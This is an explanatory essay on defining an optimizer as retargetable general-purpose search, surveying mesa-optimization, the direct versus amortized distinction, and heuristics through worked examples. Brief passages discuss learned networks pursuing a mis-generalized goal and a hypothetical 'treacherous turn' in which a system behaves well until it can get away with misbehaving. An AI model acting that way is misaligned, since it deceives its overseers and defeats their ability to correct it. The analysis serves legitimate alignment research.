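# Retargetable general-purpose search as a definition of an optimizer

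## What it means to define an optimizer by its internal search

Many AI safety researchers use the word *optimizer* for a system that internally searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on some objective. Some also require that the search be *retargetable*, meaning that it would work about as well if given a different objective. The definition matters most for neural networks, because a training process, not a programmer, produces their inner workings. If those workings include a search, the network has its own objective, which may differ from the one its developers intended.

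A route planner illustrates the idea. Its map has five towns, A to E, joined by seven roads with driving times in minutes of A–B 4, A–C 2, B–C 1, B–D 5, C–D 8, C–E 7 and D–E 4. To find the fastest route from A to D, the program works outward from A, always extending the shortest route it has so far. It reaches C first, at 2 minutes, and then B through C at 3 minutes, which is faster than the direct road at 4. Continuing from B, it reaches D at 8 minutes, less than the 10 minutes for A–C–D, so it returns A–C–B–D. If the destination is changed from D to E, the same code running on the same map returns A–C–E, at 9 minutes.

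The *search* here is the process that finds a route meeting the criterion. It did not have to list all six possible routes from A to D, though a method that did would also count as search. The route is a *plan*. The *objective* is the criterion that ranks the routes, here the fewest minutes among routes ending at the chosen town, and that town is the *target* or *goal*. Planners for larger maps usually add a *heuristic*, a quick estimate used to decide where to search first. Straight-line distance to the destination is a common one.

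Painted road signs can send a driver on the same 8-minute trip that the program would plan. The sign at A points to C, the sign at C points to B, and the sign at B points to D. Together the signs make up a *policy*, a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. Somebody may well have used the program to decide what to paint, but no search happens once the signs are up. To send the driver to E, somebody has to work out what to put on the sign at C and then repaint it.

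### The 2019 definition

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches a space of outputs, policies, plans or strategies for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Several of the later writers discussed below start from this definition or react to it.

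The route planner meets all three conditions. Its search space is the set of routes, and the destination is stored in its memory as data that the search uses. The signs meet none of the conditions. By the same test, planning algorithms are optimizers, and so are learning algorithms, since they search through possible settings of a network's parameters. An image classifier generally isn't an optimizer, even though training has optimized it for low error.

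Hubinger and colleagues explicitly define an optimizer by its internal structure, meaning the algorithm it physically runs, rather than by its behaviour. They illustrate this with a bottle cap, an example they credit to a 2018 post by Daniel Filan. A bottle cap is not an optimizer because it runs no algorithm, even though it keeps water in a bottle very reliably and could be described as maximizing the amount of water inside. The optimizer is the person who designed the cap by searching through possible tools for one that would hold water.

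In a 2021 interview on Filan's podcast, AXRP, Evan Hubinger granted that optimization is "notoriously difficult to define", then discussed why not to define it by behaviour, which is much easier to observe. One reason is that different internal structures can produce the same behaviour. A model that searches and a model that consists of many heuristics can give the same results throughout training, then different results in a new situation. For example, if the road from B to D closes, the planner switches to A–C–D, which takes 10 minutes, while the signs still send the driver to B.

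Hubinger's other reason is that he wants to be able to ask how likely training is to produce an optimizer. When several networks would do equally well on the training data, the training method's inductive biases (its built-in preferences for some networks over others) determine which one it produces. Those biases act on a network's internals, so one cannot say whether they favour optimizers without knowing what an optimizer looks like inside. Filan objected that gradient descent (the standard training method, which adjusts parameters in small steps to improve a score) selects mostly on behaviour, and that people can say very little about the internals of networks anyway. Hubinger agreed with both points and called the focus on behaviour a problem in itself. His reply gives a good reason to want a structural definition but doesn't make one easier to apply, because a network's weights are much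 harder to interpret than the planner's code.

### Two optimizers and two kinds of objective

When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the *base optimizer* and the trained network the *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word they give as the opposite of "meta". The term refers to the network itself, described by the kind of algorithm it runs, and they warn against reading it as a smaller agent inside the network. As an example, they point to TreeQN, a network whose designers built a tree search into it, and suggest that training might find something similar on its own.

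The training process and the network it trains each have their own objective. The base objective is what the programmers specify, such as a reward for finishing a task. The *mesa-objective* is the criterion the network uses in its own search. No programmer writes it down, and training only favours whichever mesa-objective happens to produce good scores.

The goal a network learns can differ from the intended one for a long time before anyone notices. Suppose a network learns to walk through mazes for a reward of 1 each time it reaches a door, and every door in training is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red then earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the network might reliably go to the red objects. It would still be very good at navigating mazes, but it would be pursuing the wrong goal.

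That would not quite show that the network has a mesa-objective about red things, because a mesa-objective exists only where a search is using it. Hubinger and colleagues use the term *behavioural objective* for what a system appears to be optimizing when observed from outside. Formally, it is whatever would be recovered by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Arguably everything has a behavioural objective. A bottle cap perfectly maximizes an objective that scores 1 for doing what that bottle cap does and 0 for anything else, though this objective is useless. The network in the maze might plan routes to red objects, or it might have learned a reflex of turning towards red, and an observer could infer the same behavioural objective in both cases.

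Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that there was "no general and precise definition of 'optimizer'", which, together with weak tools for interpreting networks, would make it hard to tell whether a given model was a mesa-optimizer. They raise a more serious reservation in a footnote. Their ultimate concern is a system that steadily pushes towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They think it is reasonable to assume that search gives a system enough structure to expect this, but add that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. If it is not necessary, a network made only of learned rules could push just as steadily towards a bad outcome, and the definition would miss it. Search would also not be sufficient if a network could search all the time and still have no stable aim.

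People also disagree about what counts as "search". *Searching for Search*, a 2022 essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, lists processes that most people would agree are searches, such as A\*, a standard path-finding algorithm, and Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible lines of play in a game. It also lists disputed cases, including gradient descent. This is awkward for a definition based on search, because Hubinger and colleagues give learning algorithms as their first example of an optimizer. *Defining optimization*, an undated page by researchers in agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are), reports that the field has not yet accepted any formal definition of optimization and lists finding one among their core research problems.

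### What later writers added

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an "optimizing system" without requiring search. An optimizing system is a whole physical system, including both whatever is acting and whatever it acts on, that moves from a wide range of starting states towards a small set of target states and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley qualifies, and so does a growing tree. A bottle cap also fails this definition, but for a different reason, because a water molecule placed outside the bottle shows no tendency to go back in. Unlike Flint, Hubinger and colleagues exclude the tree. They describe plants as carrying out heuristics that evolution selected in advance, which makes them products of optimization rather than optimizers.

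Flint then compares optimizing systems on several scales, including *retargetability*, which is whether a microscopic change to the system can leave it optimizing just as before, but towards different target states. A robot that moves a vase to a given spot is retargetable, because changing a few memory registers makes it move the vase somewhere else. The ball in the valley generally is not. The tree is in between, since giving it leaves of another shape would mean editing the DNA in all its cells at once. Retargetability comes in degrees, and a system can lack it and still be an optimizing system.

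Finding the right thing to change takes some care even in a tiny program. Flint's first example is eight lines of code that compute the square root of 2 by gradient descent. One line calculates an error, (x² − 2)², and labels it the objective. Another calculates the slope of that error, 4x(x² − 2), which the program uses to improve its guess. The program never uses the objective line to update its guess, so changing the subtracted 2 to a 3 there doesn't affect the answer, while the same change in the slope line makes the program return the square root of 3. An objective can therefore be written explicitly in a system without steering it, so it helps that Hubinger and colleagues define the mesa-objective as the one in active use.

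Flint also doubts that "is X an optimizer?" always has an answer, because many systems do not divide into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, commented under *The ground of optimization* that he did not like the 2019 definition. He usually means something looser, a network whose parameters carry out a computation that does "reasoning". That covers more systems, but "reasoning" is even harder to define than "search".

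John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who posts as johnswentworth (2022), coined the term *general-purpose search*. In *What's General-Purpose Search* he defines it as a process that takes in a goal or problem from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it or scores well on it. The definition leaves open how the process finds the plan, and how it could do so efficiently is a separate question. Because the process accepts many goals, one can retarget it by giving it a different one. A\*, for instance, accepts any start and end point on a map.

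Oliver Sourbut replied that this definition was slightly too broad. It seems to include the standard least-squares formula for fitting a line to data, which takes any suitable table of numbers and gives the best fit in a single calculation. That calculation doesn't compare proposed solutions, and Sourbut would reserve the word "search" for algorithms that do. He allowed that the phrase "fairly broad range" might exclude the formula, but that depends on how broad the range must be, which nobody has specified.

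The 2019 definition by Hubinger and colleagues requires that the system represent its objective, but not that anyone be able to replace that objective, so a search with one permanent objective would qualify. They do discuss a learned program that could solve every maze, but that program pursues one goal in many mazes, whereas Wentworth means a search that can pursue many goals. The two ideas are easy to confuse. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, writes "general-purpose (i.e. retargetable)" and cites the 2019 argument as the reason to expect such a search in trained systems. That argument, if it is right, only supports expecting a search. Wentworth argues separately that the search would accept other goals, and this further argument needs its own evidence.

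### Three separate claims

Anyone who calls a trained network a retargetable general-purpose optimizer is therefore making three claims: that it searches, that its search can handle a broad range of goals, and that changing only its target would make it competently pursue the new one. Evidence for one claim may be irrelevant to the others. For example, the route planner searches, and a user can change its target with one keystroke, but few people would call it general because it can only find routes between towns on its map.

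A system can search without being easy to retarget. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, searches by looking ahead through possible moves and replies. A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* asked what would happen if someone wanted it to aim for something else, such as having as many pawns as possible. The look-ahead could serve the new target, but Stockfish owes much of its speed to heuristics that estimate whether a move is likely to win the game, and these would not help in a game about pawns. Its table of solved endgames would also be useless, and somebody would probably have to compute a new one from scratch. The commenter was reasoning from how the engine works and did not report trying it. If that reasoning is right, changing only the target would leave a program that still searches, but far less efficiently for pawns than Stockfish does for wins.

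## What makes a search general-purpose

Stockfish's trouble with pawns is one case of a conflict that any general-purpose search faces. Fast searches rely on heuristics, and most heuristics suit one kind of task, so a search that accepts many goals may be slow at nearly all of them. People seem to handle many kinds of tasks anyway. Wentworth lists jobs that one of the people behind the online forum LessWrong did over a couple of years, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, moderating online debates and shipping books abroad by Christmas. This person did most of the jobs decently despite doing them only once, so he can't have needed a whole new set of heuristics for each.

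Ordinary software can accept a broad range of goals, as Wentworth's definition requires. In constraint programming, a user states the constraints on a solution and a general-purpose solver searches for one that satisfies them (Rossi, van Beek and Walsh, *Constraint Programming*, 2007), so the same solver could fill in a sudoku or draw up a school timetable. To be useful, the search must also take little enough computation to run. Geffner, in *Heuristics, Planning and Cognition*, recalls that the computer scientist Judea Pearl wrote a book on heuristics while pondering how people solve such a wide range of problems with so little effort.

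A search is general-purpose if it can solve a wide range of problems without excessive computation. The other properties are mostly ways to achieve both at once. A search can run itself on smaller subproblems, produce heuristics by a general method, or reuse old heuristics when the goal changes. A search that lacks any of these could still meet the definition, though it would probably be slow.

Wentworth asks a general-purpose search to solve only a broad range of problems, ideally in some realistic environment, because solving every problem, or even every problem with a short description, would be *NP-hard*. That means it would be at least as hard as any problem whose proposed answers a computer can check quickly. Nobody has found a method that solves all of those without the running time becoming impractical as the problems grow. For example, a plan made up of 100 yes-or-no decisions has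 about 10³⁰ versions, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. Cleverer methods avoid this for many problems but not for all. Some problems can't be solved in general by any program, such as working out whether a given program will ever stop.

### Planning without listing whole plans

Wentworth wrote the essay after finding that people meant very different things by "search". Many pictured what he calls "babble and prune", in which a system proposes complete solutions, discards the bad ones and repeats. They saw that this is usually far too slow and concluded that trained networks would not do it. Wentworth agrees that this method is slow but says search doesn't have to work that way.

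His example is a person planning a trip to the grocery store. A dozen stores are spread around town, so one will probably be close by at any time, and the person can choose a store later. Their calendar is tight, so they first look for a free slot. The store should then be near whatever comes before or after that slot. Frozen food has to go straight into the freezer, so the trip should come just before going home, probably late in the day. The person doesn't need to consider the exact route or the space in the car's trunk yet.

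Most of this reasoning is about constraints. Wentworth calls time a *taut* constraint, because it rules out most plans, and location a *slack* one, because almost any plan can satisfy it. The order in which the planner handles them matters. Suppose the week has 40 half-hour slots, and there are 12 stores with 5 routes to each, which makes 2,400 complete plans. Someone who picks the slot first, then the store, then the route makes at most 40 + 12 + 5 = 57 comparisons. This works only if the choices hardly affect one another. If the only free slot fell when every store was shut, the planner would have to start again.

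*Searching for Search* suggests a way to measure how much each step of a search narrows the options. Finding one solution among 2ᴺ candidates counts as N bits of optimization, so picking one grocery plan out of 2,400 takes about 11 bits. Choosing the time slot supplies about 5 of them before the person considers any store. *Searching for Search* adds that people also shrink a problem by describing it more abstractly. Chess masters remember groups of pieces as single units, which helps them memorize positions from real games but not positions with randomly placed pieces.

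Leon Lang, commenting on Wentworth's essay, doubted that such a search avoids proposing and discarding candidates. A website that lists the open stores still has to go through a database of all the stores, and chess players sometimes try out one move after another. Wentworth replied that proposing candidates is fine for a small subproblem but scales very badly as the number of separate choices grows, so most of the useful work lies in reducing one big problem to several small ones. The reply seems right to me as a point about algorithms, though the grocery trip is only an illustration and can't show how people plan.

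### A\* in a small maze

A\* also works without proposing whole plans. This maze is small enough to count the steps. S is the start, G is the goal and # marks a wall. Each move goes one square up, down, left or right.

```
     a  b  c  d  e  f  g
1    .  .  .  .  .  .  .
2    .  .  .  .  .  .  .
3    .  .  S  .  #  .  G
4    .  .  .  .  #  .  .
5    .  .  .  .  #  .  .
```

A\* keeps a list of squares that it has reached but not yet expanded. To *expand* a square is to look at its neighbours and add any new ones to the list. Each square n on the list has a score

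f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of moves from S to n, and h(n) is a heuristic estimate of the number of moves from n to G. A\* always expands the square with the lowest f, and it stops when that square is G. In this example ties go to the square with the higher g, and then to the one nearer the top.

The estimate, h, is what the length of the shortest route would be if the grid had no walls: the number of columns to cross plus the number of rows. At the start, h is 4, but the true distance is 6 because the route has to go around the wall.

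S therefore has f = 0 + 4 = 4. The square to its right, d3, has f = 1 + 3 = 4, while the other three neighbours have f = 1 + 5 = 6. A\* expands d3, where the wall blocks its way, and every square left on the list now has f = 6. A\* picks d2 by the tie rule, then goes through e2, f2 and g2 to G. It has expanded six squares, all of them on the route it returns. If h is 0 everywhere instead, the same program spreads out from S in all directions and expands 27 of the 32 open squares before it reaches G. With other tie rules, it would expand between 6 and 11 squares with the estimate, and between 26 and 28 without it.

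Dropping constraints to get an easier problem is called *relaxation*. Every route through the maze is also legal in the empty grid, so the shortest route in the empty grid is never longer than the shortest one in the maze. Hansson, Mayer and Yung call a heuristic that underestimates the remaining cost *admissible*, and note that algorithms such as A\* can use admissible heuristics to find optimal solutions.

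The method is much older than the debate about trained networks. Pearl's *On the Discovery and Generation of Certain Heuristics* (1983) showed that typical heuristics for several popular problems come from deleting constraints and solving what is left. It also outlined a way to do this mechanically, by refining and deleting constraints until the problem splits at least partly into separate pieces. The empty grid splits this way because moves across and moves down no longer affect each other. The relaxed problem has to be this easy for the heuristic to be useful. At S, the exact estimate of 6 would be more accurate than 4, but computing it would require solving the maze.

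Wentworth uses relaxation to show that general methods for producing heuristics exist, so a search can have a broad range and still be fast. He also applies it to the grocery trip, where the relaxed problem is to find a free slot and ignore everything else. Lang objected that "relax the problem" isn't a clear instruction, because you need a good way of dividing up the problem before you can tell what to drop. I think this is a real gap, since Pearl's scheme starts from a written specification that lists the constraints, and a shopper has no such list. Relaxation is still used in automated planning, where a specification does exist. For example, the evolved heuristic in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026) adds up the cost of the steps in a relaxed plan.

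### Moving the goal

Suppose the goal moves from g3 to f5, in the bottom row on the far side of the wall. Nobody has to design a new heuristic, because h can still count the columns and rows to the goal and ignore the walls. A\* now finds a route of 7 moves after expanding 12 squares, compared with 30 when h is 0. The heuristic helps less than before. Five of the 12 squares are in the dead end at the bottom left, which looks close to f5 only because h ignores the wall.

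Wentworth argues that heuristics tend to depend on the environment but not much on the exact goal. For example, a person with a full calendar benefits from looking for a free slot first, whether they are planning a meeting, a workout or a vacation. That heuristic would be less useful to someone with plenty of free time, whatever the goal.

Wentworth gives two reasons to expect the pattern. One is that problems in the same environment share many constraints. Every plan must obey the laws of physics and fit within a person's limited money and time. Often the same few constraints are the main obstacles across many problems. He connects this with *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different goals often call for the same intermediate steps. *Searching for Search* gives the example that almost any long trip involves booking a flight and getting to the airport, wherever the traveller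 is going.

Wentworth's other reason is what he calls *natural abstraction*. Distant parts of the world mostly affect each other through a few summary variables, and noise wipes out the remaining detail. What happens inside a faraway warehouse matters to a customer mainly through the price and the delivery date. If so, influencing those few variables should help with many different goals. This is a broader claim about the world, and he offers no measurements for it in the essay. The argument from shared constraints is easier to accept because anyone can check it against particular cases.

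In the maze, the claim holds when the goal is to reach a particular square, but it fails when the goal is to step on every open square at least once. The walls haven't changed, but there is no longer a single square to measure the distance to, so the old estimate is no longer useful. This fits a qualification in Lang's summary of the essay, that heuristics carry over at least between goals of a similar type, such as reaching one city or another. The pawn version of chess also changes the type of goal.

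Relaxation can still produce a heuristic for the new task. Without the rule that each move must go to a neighbouring square, each unvisited square takes one move to visit, so the number of unvisited squares, initially 31, is an admissible estimate. A general method for making heuristics therefore works for more tasks than any single heuristic, provided that the system has the method and not just the heuristics it has already produced.

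Current research on planning often reuses heuristics within one environment. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) uses a standard language that describes a domain, such as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, separately from each problem in it. The problem supplies the objects, the starting state and the goal. For domains where a compact set of rules can't solve the problems, the aim is to learn heuristics that speed up search on any problem in the domain. A heuristic that did this for Sokoban would be general across Sokoban puzzles, but there is no reason to think it would help with anything else.

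### Subproblems and stored answers

A search can also change its target while it runs. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, a program might first plan the leg to Sacramento by calling the same path-finding routine with Sacramento as the destination. This is *recursion*, and Wentworth sees it as a major reason why a search would be retargetable. A routine with Seattle built in as the destination couldn't plan that first leg. As *Searching for Search* also notes, the argument applies even to a system that only ever has one overall goal, because its subproblems have their own targets. However, the A\* program solves the maze without recursion. It finds routes to many intermediate squares, but it always estimates the distance to G.

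Subproblems are harder to separate in most other tasks than on a road map. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell give the example of someone who needs cocoa powder to bake a cake. Getting the cocoa in a way that shatters the eggs would not help, so they conclude that a subgoal comes with implicit constraints against making the other subgoals much harder. If a search called itself with only "get cocoa powder" as the goal, a plan that broke the eggs could still score well. The search would need to pass the constraints along with the goal, so it would have to handle a wide range of constraints as well as goals.

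Storing the answers to common subproblems, or *caching*, also saves work. In the maze, each of the ten squares to the right of the wall has a shortest route from S through e2, so a program that stored the three moves from S to e2 could use them for ten goals. Wentworth doesn't count caching as a heuristic, since it mostly speeds up a search without steering it. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, disagreed. Bushnaq wrote that when a problem looks hard, one finds a closely related easy problem, which may be easy because it has fewer constraints or because one already knows the answer. Whether or not it counts as a heuristic, caching makes a search more general only if the same subproblems recur under different goals.

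### Disputes about the definition

Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) uses "search" differently, to mean a process that evaluates a number of candidates before returning the best one. The more candidates a process considers, the more search-like it is. A\* is a central example because it typically evaluates millions of candidates on realistic problems, and a thermostat is a central counterexample. He considers people "not very search-like" because they might consider a few dozen possibilities and otherwise rely on abstraction and analogy.

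Wentworth's definition centres on people, and it also differs from Vendrov's on what a better heuristic does. In the maze, the wall-free estimate cut the number of squares expanded from 27 to 6. By Vendrov's measure this made the program less of a search, while under Wentworth's definition it is the same search done efficiently. Vendrov noted that with an infinitely efficient search "you never even consider suboptimal actions". To avoid confusion, he switched to the term *selection*, which he took from the researcher Abram Demski.

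A commenter under Vendrov's essay complained that Wentworth's definition was far too broad because it seemed to cover lookup tables and "literally every way to solve problems". A table for the maze above could return a route to any goal with 992 entries, one for each pair of different start and goal squares. Wentworth answered that the definition excludes methods specific to a small number of problems, but he didn't give a number. A grid of 35 squares can have about 34 billion arrangements of walls. A table covering them all would need separate entries for each arrangement, while the A\* program would stay the same length.

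That answer deals with tables but not with every method that works without searching. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* also describes compact *general policies*, which need no search and aim to solve any problem in a domain. Giving such a policy a new goal and recording the actions it chooses produces a plan. If the domain were broad enough, the policy would count as a search under the wording of Wentworth's definition, which seems wrong to me. Accepting many goals is evidence of generality, but showing that a search produced the plans requires further evidence.

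Oliver Sourbut's narrower sense of "search", which requires weighing proposals, offers a way to decide what counts as search. A single proposal can be enough. Somebody with very good heuristics might think of one method, judge that it will work and go ahead. This is still a search because they would have tried something else if they had judged that the method would fail. This definition includes efficient planners, but it makes search harder to detect, because an observer would have to find out what the system would have done with a worse proposal.

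Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, asked why Wentworth didn't say "general-purpose planning" instead. Turner wrote that "search" makes people think of particular algorithms such as A\*, which may look nothing like the process in question. Turner admitted that "planning" has the same problem, because it is also the name of a subfield of AI. Wentworth replied that he wanted readers to think of algorithms like A\*, because they don't work by proposing and discarding whole plans either. Turner was still confused about what the essay was arguing when the exchange ended.

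Search can be hard to spot inside a network. According to *Searching for Search*, a learned search might never represent a complete solution. A chess-playing network could search over threats instead of moves, or solve simplified subproblems without ever referring to the final goal. It might also store its candidates in a form so compressed that they are hard to tell from noise. An investigator who looked only for a list of possible plans could therefore wrongly conclude that the network doesn't search.

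Generality is easier to test from outside, because one can give a system a new goal and check whether its plan works. Nathan Helm-Burger, commenting on Wentworth's essay, proposed testing whether a system can come up with new heuristics when a task calls for them. He expected a system with that ability to do far better on novel tasks than one that keeps reusing a few heuristics, and suggested that somebody design a set of problems to distinguish the two.

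## Search at runtime compared with answers learned in training

The route planner and the painted signs send a driver from A to D by the same roads. The planner computes the route when somebody asks for it, while whoever painted the signs worked it out beforehand. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge (2022) borrows names for these two approaches from Bayesian statistics. *Direct optimization* means working out a good answer to the current case at runtime. *Amortized optimization* means learning a mapping from cases to answers in advance, so that a new case needs little or no search. Learning the mapping takes a lot of computation, but each use takes little, so the average computation per answer falls with every use.

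In a slightly simplified form, the two calculations are:

```
direct:      y*(x) = argmin over y of   L(y, x)

amortized:   φ*    = argmin over φ of   the average, over dataset D,

of ℓ(y*, f(x; φ))
```

"Argmin" means the value that makes the expression after it as small as possible. In the direct formula, x is the case, y is a possible answer and L measures how bad that answer is. The minimization is repeated for every x. In the amortized formula, f is a function with adjustable parameters φ, such as a neural network with its weights. The dataset D contains cases paired with good answers y\*, and ℓ measures how far f's answer is from y\*. Training does one minimization over φ for the whole dataset, giving φ\*. The answer to a new case x is then f(x; φ\*), and calculating it doesn't use L.

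### One problem solved both ways

Suppose the task is to find the side length of a square garden from its area, x square metres. A guess of y metres has the error L = (y² − x)². A direct program can try every length from 0 to 20 metres in steps of 0.1 and return the one with the smallest error. For an area of 6 square metres, it tries 201 lengths and returns 2.4 metres, while the exact answer is about 2.449.

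An amortized program could start from three solved square gardens, with areas of 1, 4 and 9 square metres and sides of 1, 2 and 3 metres. The least-squares line fitted to them is f(x) = 0.857 + 0.245x. For an area of 6 square metres, the line gives a side of 2.33 metres, which is nearly as good as the answer from search and takes only one multiplication and one addition.

For an area of 100 square metres, the direct program returns exactly 10 metres and the line returns about 25. A more flexible function with more examples would do better, but its accuracy far from those examples would still depend on how well it happened to extend the pattern. The direct program never tries lengths above 20 metres, but raising that limit means changing one number.

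The goal can also change, for example to finding the side of a cube-shaped tank with a given volume. The direct program then needs only y³ in place of y², and for a volume of 6 cubic metres it returns 1.8 metres. The line has to be fitted again to new solved examples. Direct optimization is therefore easier to retarget in this case, though the program is so simple that it has no heuristics to go out of date.

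### The limits of each approach

Computation is the main limit on a direct optimizer. With unlimited computation it would find the best answer, but as plans get longer, there are soon too many to check. Millidge adds that direct optimization has worked very well in narrow, known settings such as board games, but has struggled when there is a very large number of possible actions, events are partly random, or the agent can't see everything that matters.

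An amortized optimizer depends on its examples. According to Millidge, even unlimited computation would only give it the best possible estimate of the answers in its dataset, which may not include the best answer to the problem. It also needs more data than search does. A chess program that searches can play arbitrarily well with only the rules and a great deal of computation, while one that learns its moves from examples would need millions of games. Good examples can also be hard to get. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, nobody supplies the correct actions, so training has to rely on indirect estimates of them.

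Millidge concludes from this, in a footnote, that asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves AI alignment could not work even in theory, because no such book exists in the training text. A better model would only get better at writing what people today would guess such a book says. This argument is reasonable for a model that only imitates existing text, but much weaker for a system that can produce its own training examples, for instance by searching for better answers than its first guess.

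He expects the difference to matter for safety. A direct optimizer's behaviour can diverge arbitrarily far from what it has done before, so if it were powerful enough, almost everything would depend on its reward function. He thinks amortized systems are less likely to make sudden jumps in ability and are probably much safer overall, provided that their training data doesn't make unsafe behaviour likely. An amortized system trained to imitate a dangerous planner would still act dangerously.

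### Hybrids

Most systems that search also use learned mappings. In the usual arrangement, according to Millidge, a learned policy suggests promising moves and a planner starts its search from those. A learned *value function*, which estimates how much future reward follows from a position, can replace the search below that position. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, uses both techniques. Millidge believes that people are also hybrids, and that the first AI systems with general human-level abilities will probably be mostly amortized with some direct optimization.

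Language models allow a simple hybrid. Suppose developers have a second model that scores answers. They can train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, which is amortized, or have it write many answers and keep the highest-scoring one, which is direct and is called *best-of-N*. If one answer in ten is good enough, a batch of 20 has about an 88% chance of containing at least one, but generating it takes 20 times as much compute as a single answer. A 2024 lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare lists best-of-N as an example of search, along with tree search and chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

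In best-of-N sampling, the *scaffold*, the ordinary software around the model, usually compares the candidate answers. The model and scaffold together search for a high-scoring answer, even if the model alone does not. Whether the system is an optimizer can therefore depend on whether the scaffold counts as part of it.

### Whether an optimizer has to search at runtime

On a strict reading, the 2019 definition requires a system to search while it is running. A purely amortized network is therefore not an optimizer, however capable it is, even though optimization produced it. Hubinger and colleagues thought that many networks of their time were probably like this. Developers used far more computation to train a network than to run it, so it made sense for most of the optimization to happen in training and leave the network with finely tuned heuristics.

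Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) argues that the word "optimizer" covers two kinds of process and that the 2019 definition includes only one. A *selection* process can try any option, learn how good it is and try again, and only the final choice matters. A *control* process gets one attempt, and every decision along the way counts. Demski's main example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which can't fly several routes and keep the best one, so it uses its sensors to correct its course in flight.

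Some missiles use a simple model of the world to track their target. Demski supposes, without being sure how real missiles work, that they then calculate their course from a formula. If so, a missile would represent its objective and calculate how to reach it without comparing any options. It would not count as an optimizer under the 2019 definition, which is strange because people build missiles to hit targets. A thermostat doesn't count either, even though it stores its target temperature explicitly.

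A chess program belongs in both categories. It gets only one attempt at each game, but it chooses its moves by comparing many possibilities. Demski calls this kind of search the best known way to build a very powerful controller, and he thinks systems become agent-like somewhere before this point. He would prefer that researchers study both kinds of process and work out the risks of each, and he does not claim that the 2019 definition is wrong.

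People are also hard to classify. Hubinger and colleagues use humans as their main example of optimizers produced by another optimizer, evolution. However, most of what people do in a day, such as walking, chatting and finding something to eat, involves little deliberate comparison of plans. It is also unclear whether the brain stores anything that should be called an objective function. People probably don't meet the definition if it requires a single explicit objective behind all of a system's behaviour.

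That requirement would be too strict. Someone who drives to work out of habit may spend Sunday evening working out how to pay off a debt. That planning is search, and the resulting plan may affect everything they do that week. Occasional search can be enough to make a system an optimizer, and to make it dangerous if its objective is bad. This argument supports using people as an example only if their planning uses some identifiable criterion, which is a question for the studies of human problem solving.

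A network can competently pursue the wrong goal without searching, as the maze network might if it turns towards red by reflex. The term "optimizer" is therefore too narrow to cover that failure in general, though it is still useful for more specific worries. Demski expects that a powerful controller without search could be severely misaligned, but not that it would explicitly plan a *treacherous turn*, in which a system behaves well until it can get away with behaving badly. He adds that nobody understands these systems well enough to be confident about this. A controller without search may also have no stored objective to find or replace.

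### Whether a fixed number of layers rules out search

Many neural networks process an input through a fixed number of layers, one after another. Millidge thought this would make it hard for a powerful direct optimizer to form inside a network, because search typically involves repeating steps and exploring branches. He was quite unsure, and said his view might change as architectures improved.

A fixed number of layers limits how many steps a search can take in sequence, but can still allow a few. An old method for finding the side of a square with area x is to guess a length y, average it with x/y, and repeat with the result. For an area of 6 and a first guess of 3, this gives 2.5, then 2.45, then 2.4495. A network could do one of these steps in each of three layers. For an area of 100, the same three steps give 18.17, 11.84 and 10.14. The last result is slightly too high because the network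 has no more layers, but it is much closer to the true answer of 10 than the 25 that the fitted line gives.

Each layer can also do many calculations at once, so the program that tries 201 lengths could calculate all 201 errors in parallel and then pick the smallest. A fixed-depth network would have more trouble with a long search in which each step depends on the result of the one before. Even then, it is hard to say what such a network can't do, because *Searching for Search* notes that the range of possible search algorithms seems much larger and more flexible than the usual examples suggest.

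There was already some evidence that networks can optimize at runtime. Millidge mentions the discovery that language models can learn to solve linear regression problems, perhaps by running something like gradient descent internally. MIT's *Solving a machine-learning mystery* describes similar work, which found that large networks can contain smaller linear models in their hidden layers and train them with simple learning algorithms. These findings don't show that networks in ordinary use do this, and linear regression is much easier than planning.

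The limit also applies only to a single pass through the network. A language model writes one piece of text, reads it back and continues, so a search could extend over many passes. Millidge thought this would probably be difficult for a model trained only to predict text, but he noted that scratchpads are meant to let models pass information from one step to the next. Reasoning models now write at length before answering, so how long they can search depends little on the number of layers.

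### A toy model of when training favours search

Hubinger and colleagues give a simple mathematical argument that varied environments favour search. Suppose a network has to deal with N situations, each needing a completely different policy. Training applies a total of P bits of optimization, where one bit halves the number of remaining options. Those bits can go toward building a search into the network or tuning it for particular situations.

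Let x be the number of bits of optimization that the network does for itself at runtime, and let f(x) be what it costs training to build a network that can do this. Training then has P − f(x) bits left for tuning. It has to divide these among N situations, so each one gets (P − f(x))/N. The runtime search doesn't have to be divided, because the network can apply all of it to whichever situation it is in. The total for each situation is

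(P − f(x))/N + x

and the model assumes that training picks the x that makes this as large as possible, without spending more than P.

For example, suppose that P = 100 and f(x) = x², so that each extra bit of search uses more of P than the last. The total is then (100 − x²)/N + x. Its slope is 1 − 2x/N, which is zero at x = N/2, but x can't be more than 10 because a search of 10 bits uses all of P.

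| Situations (N) | Best x | Cost of search, x² | Tuning per situation | Total per situation | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 99.75 | 100.25 | 100 |
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

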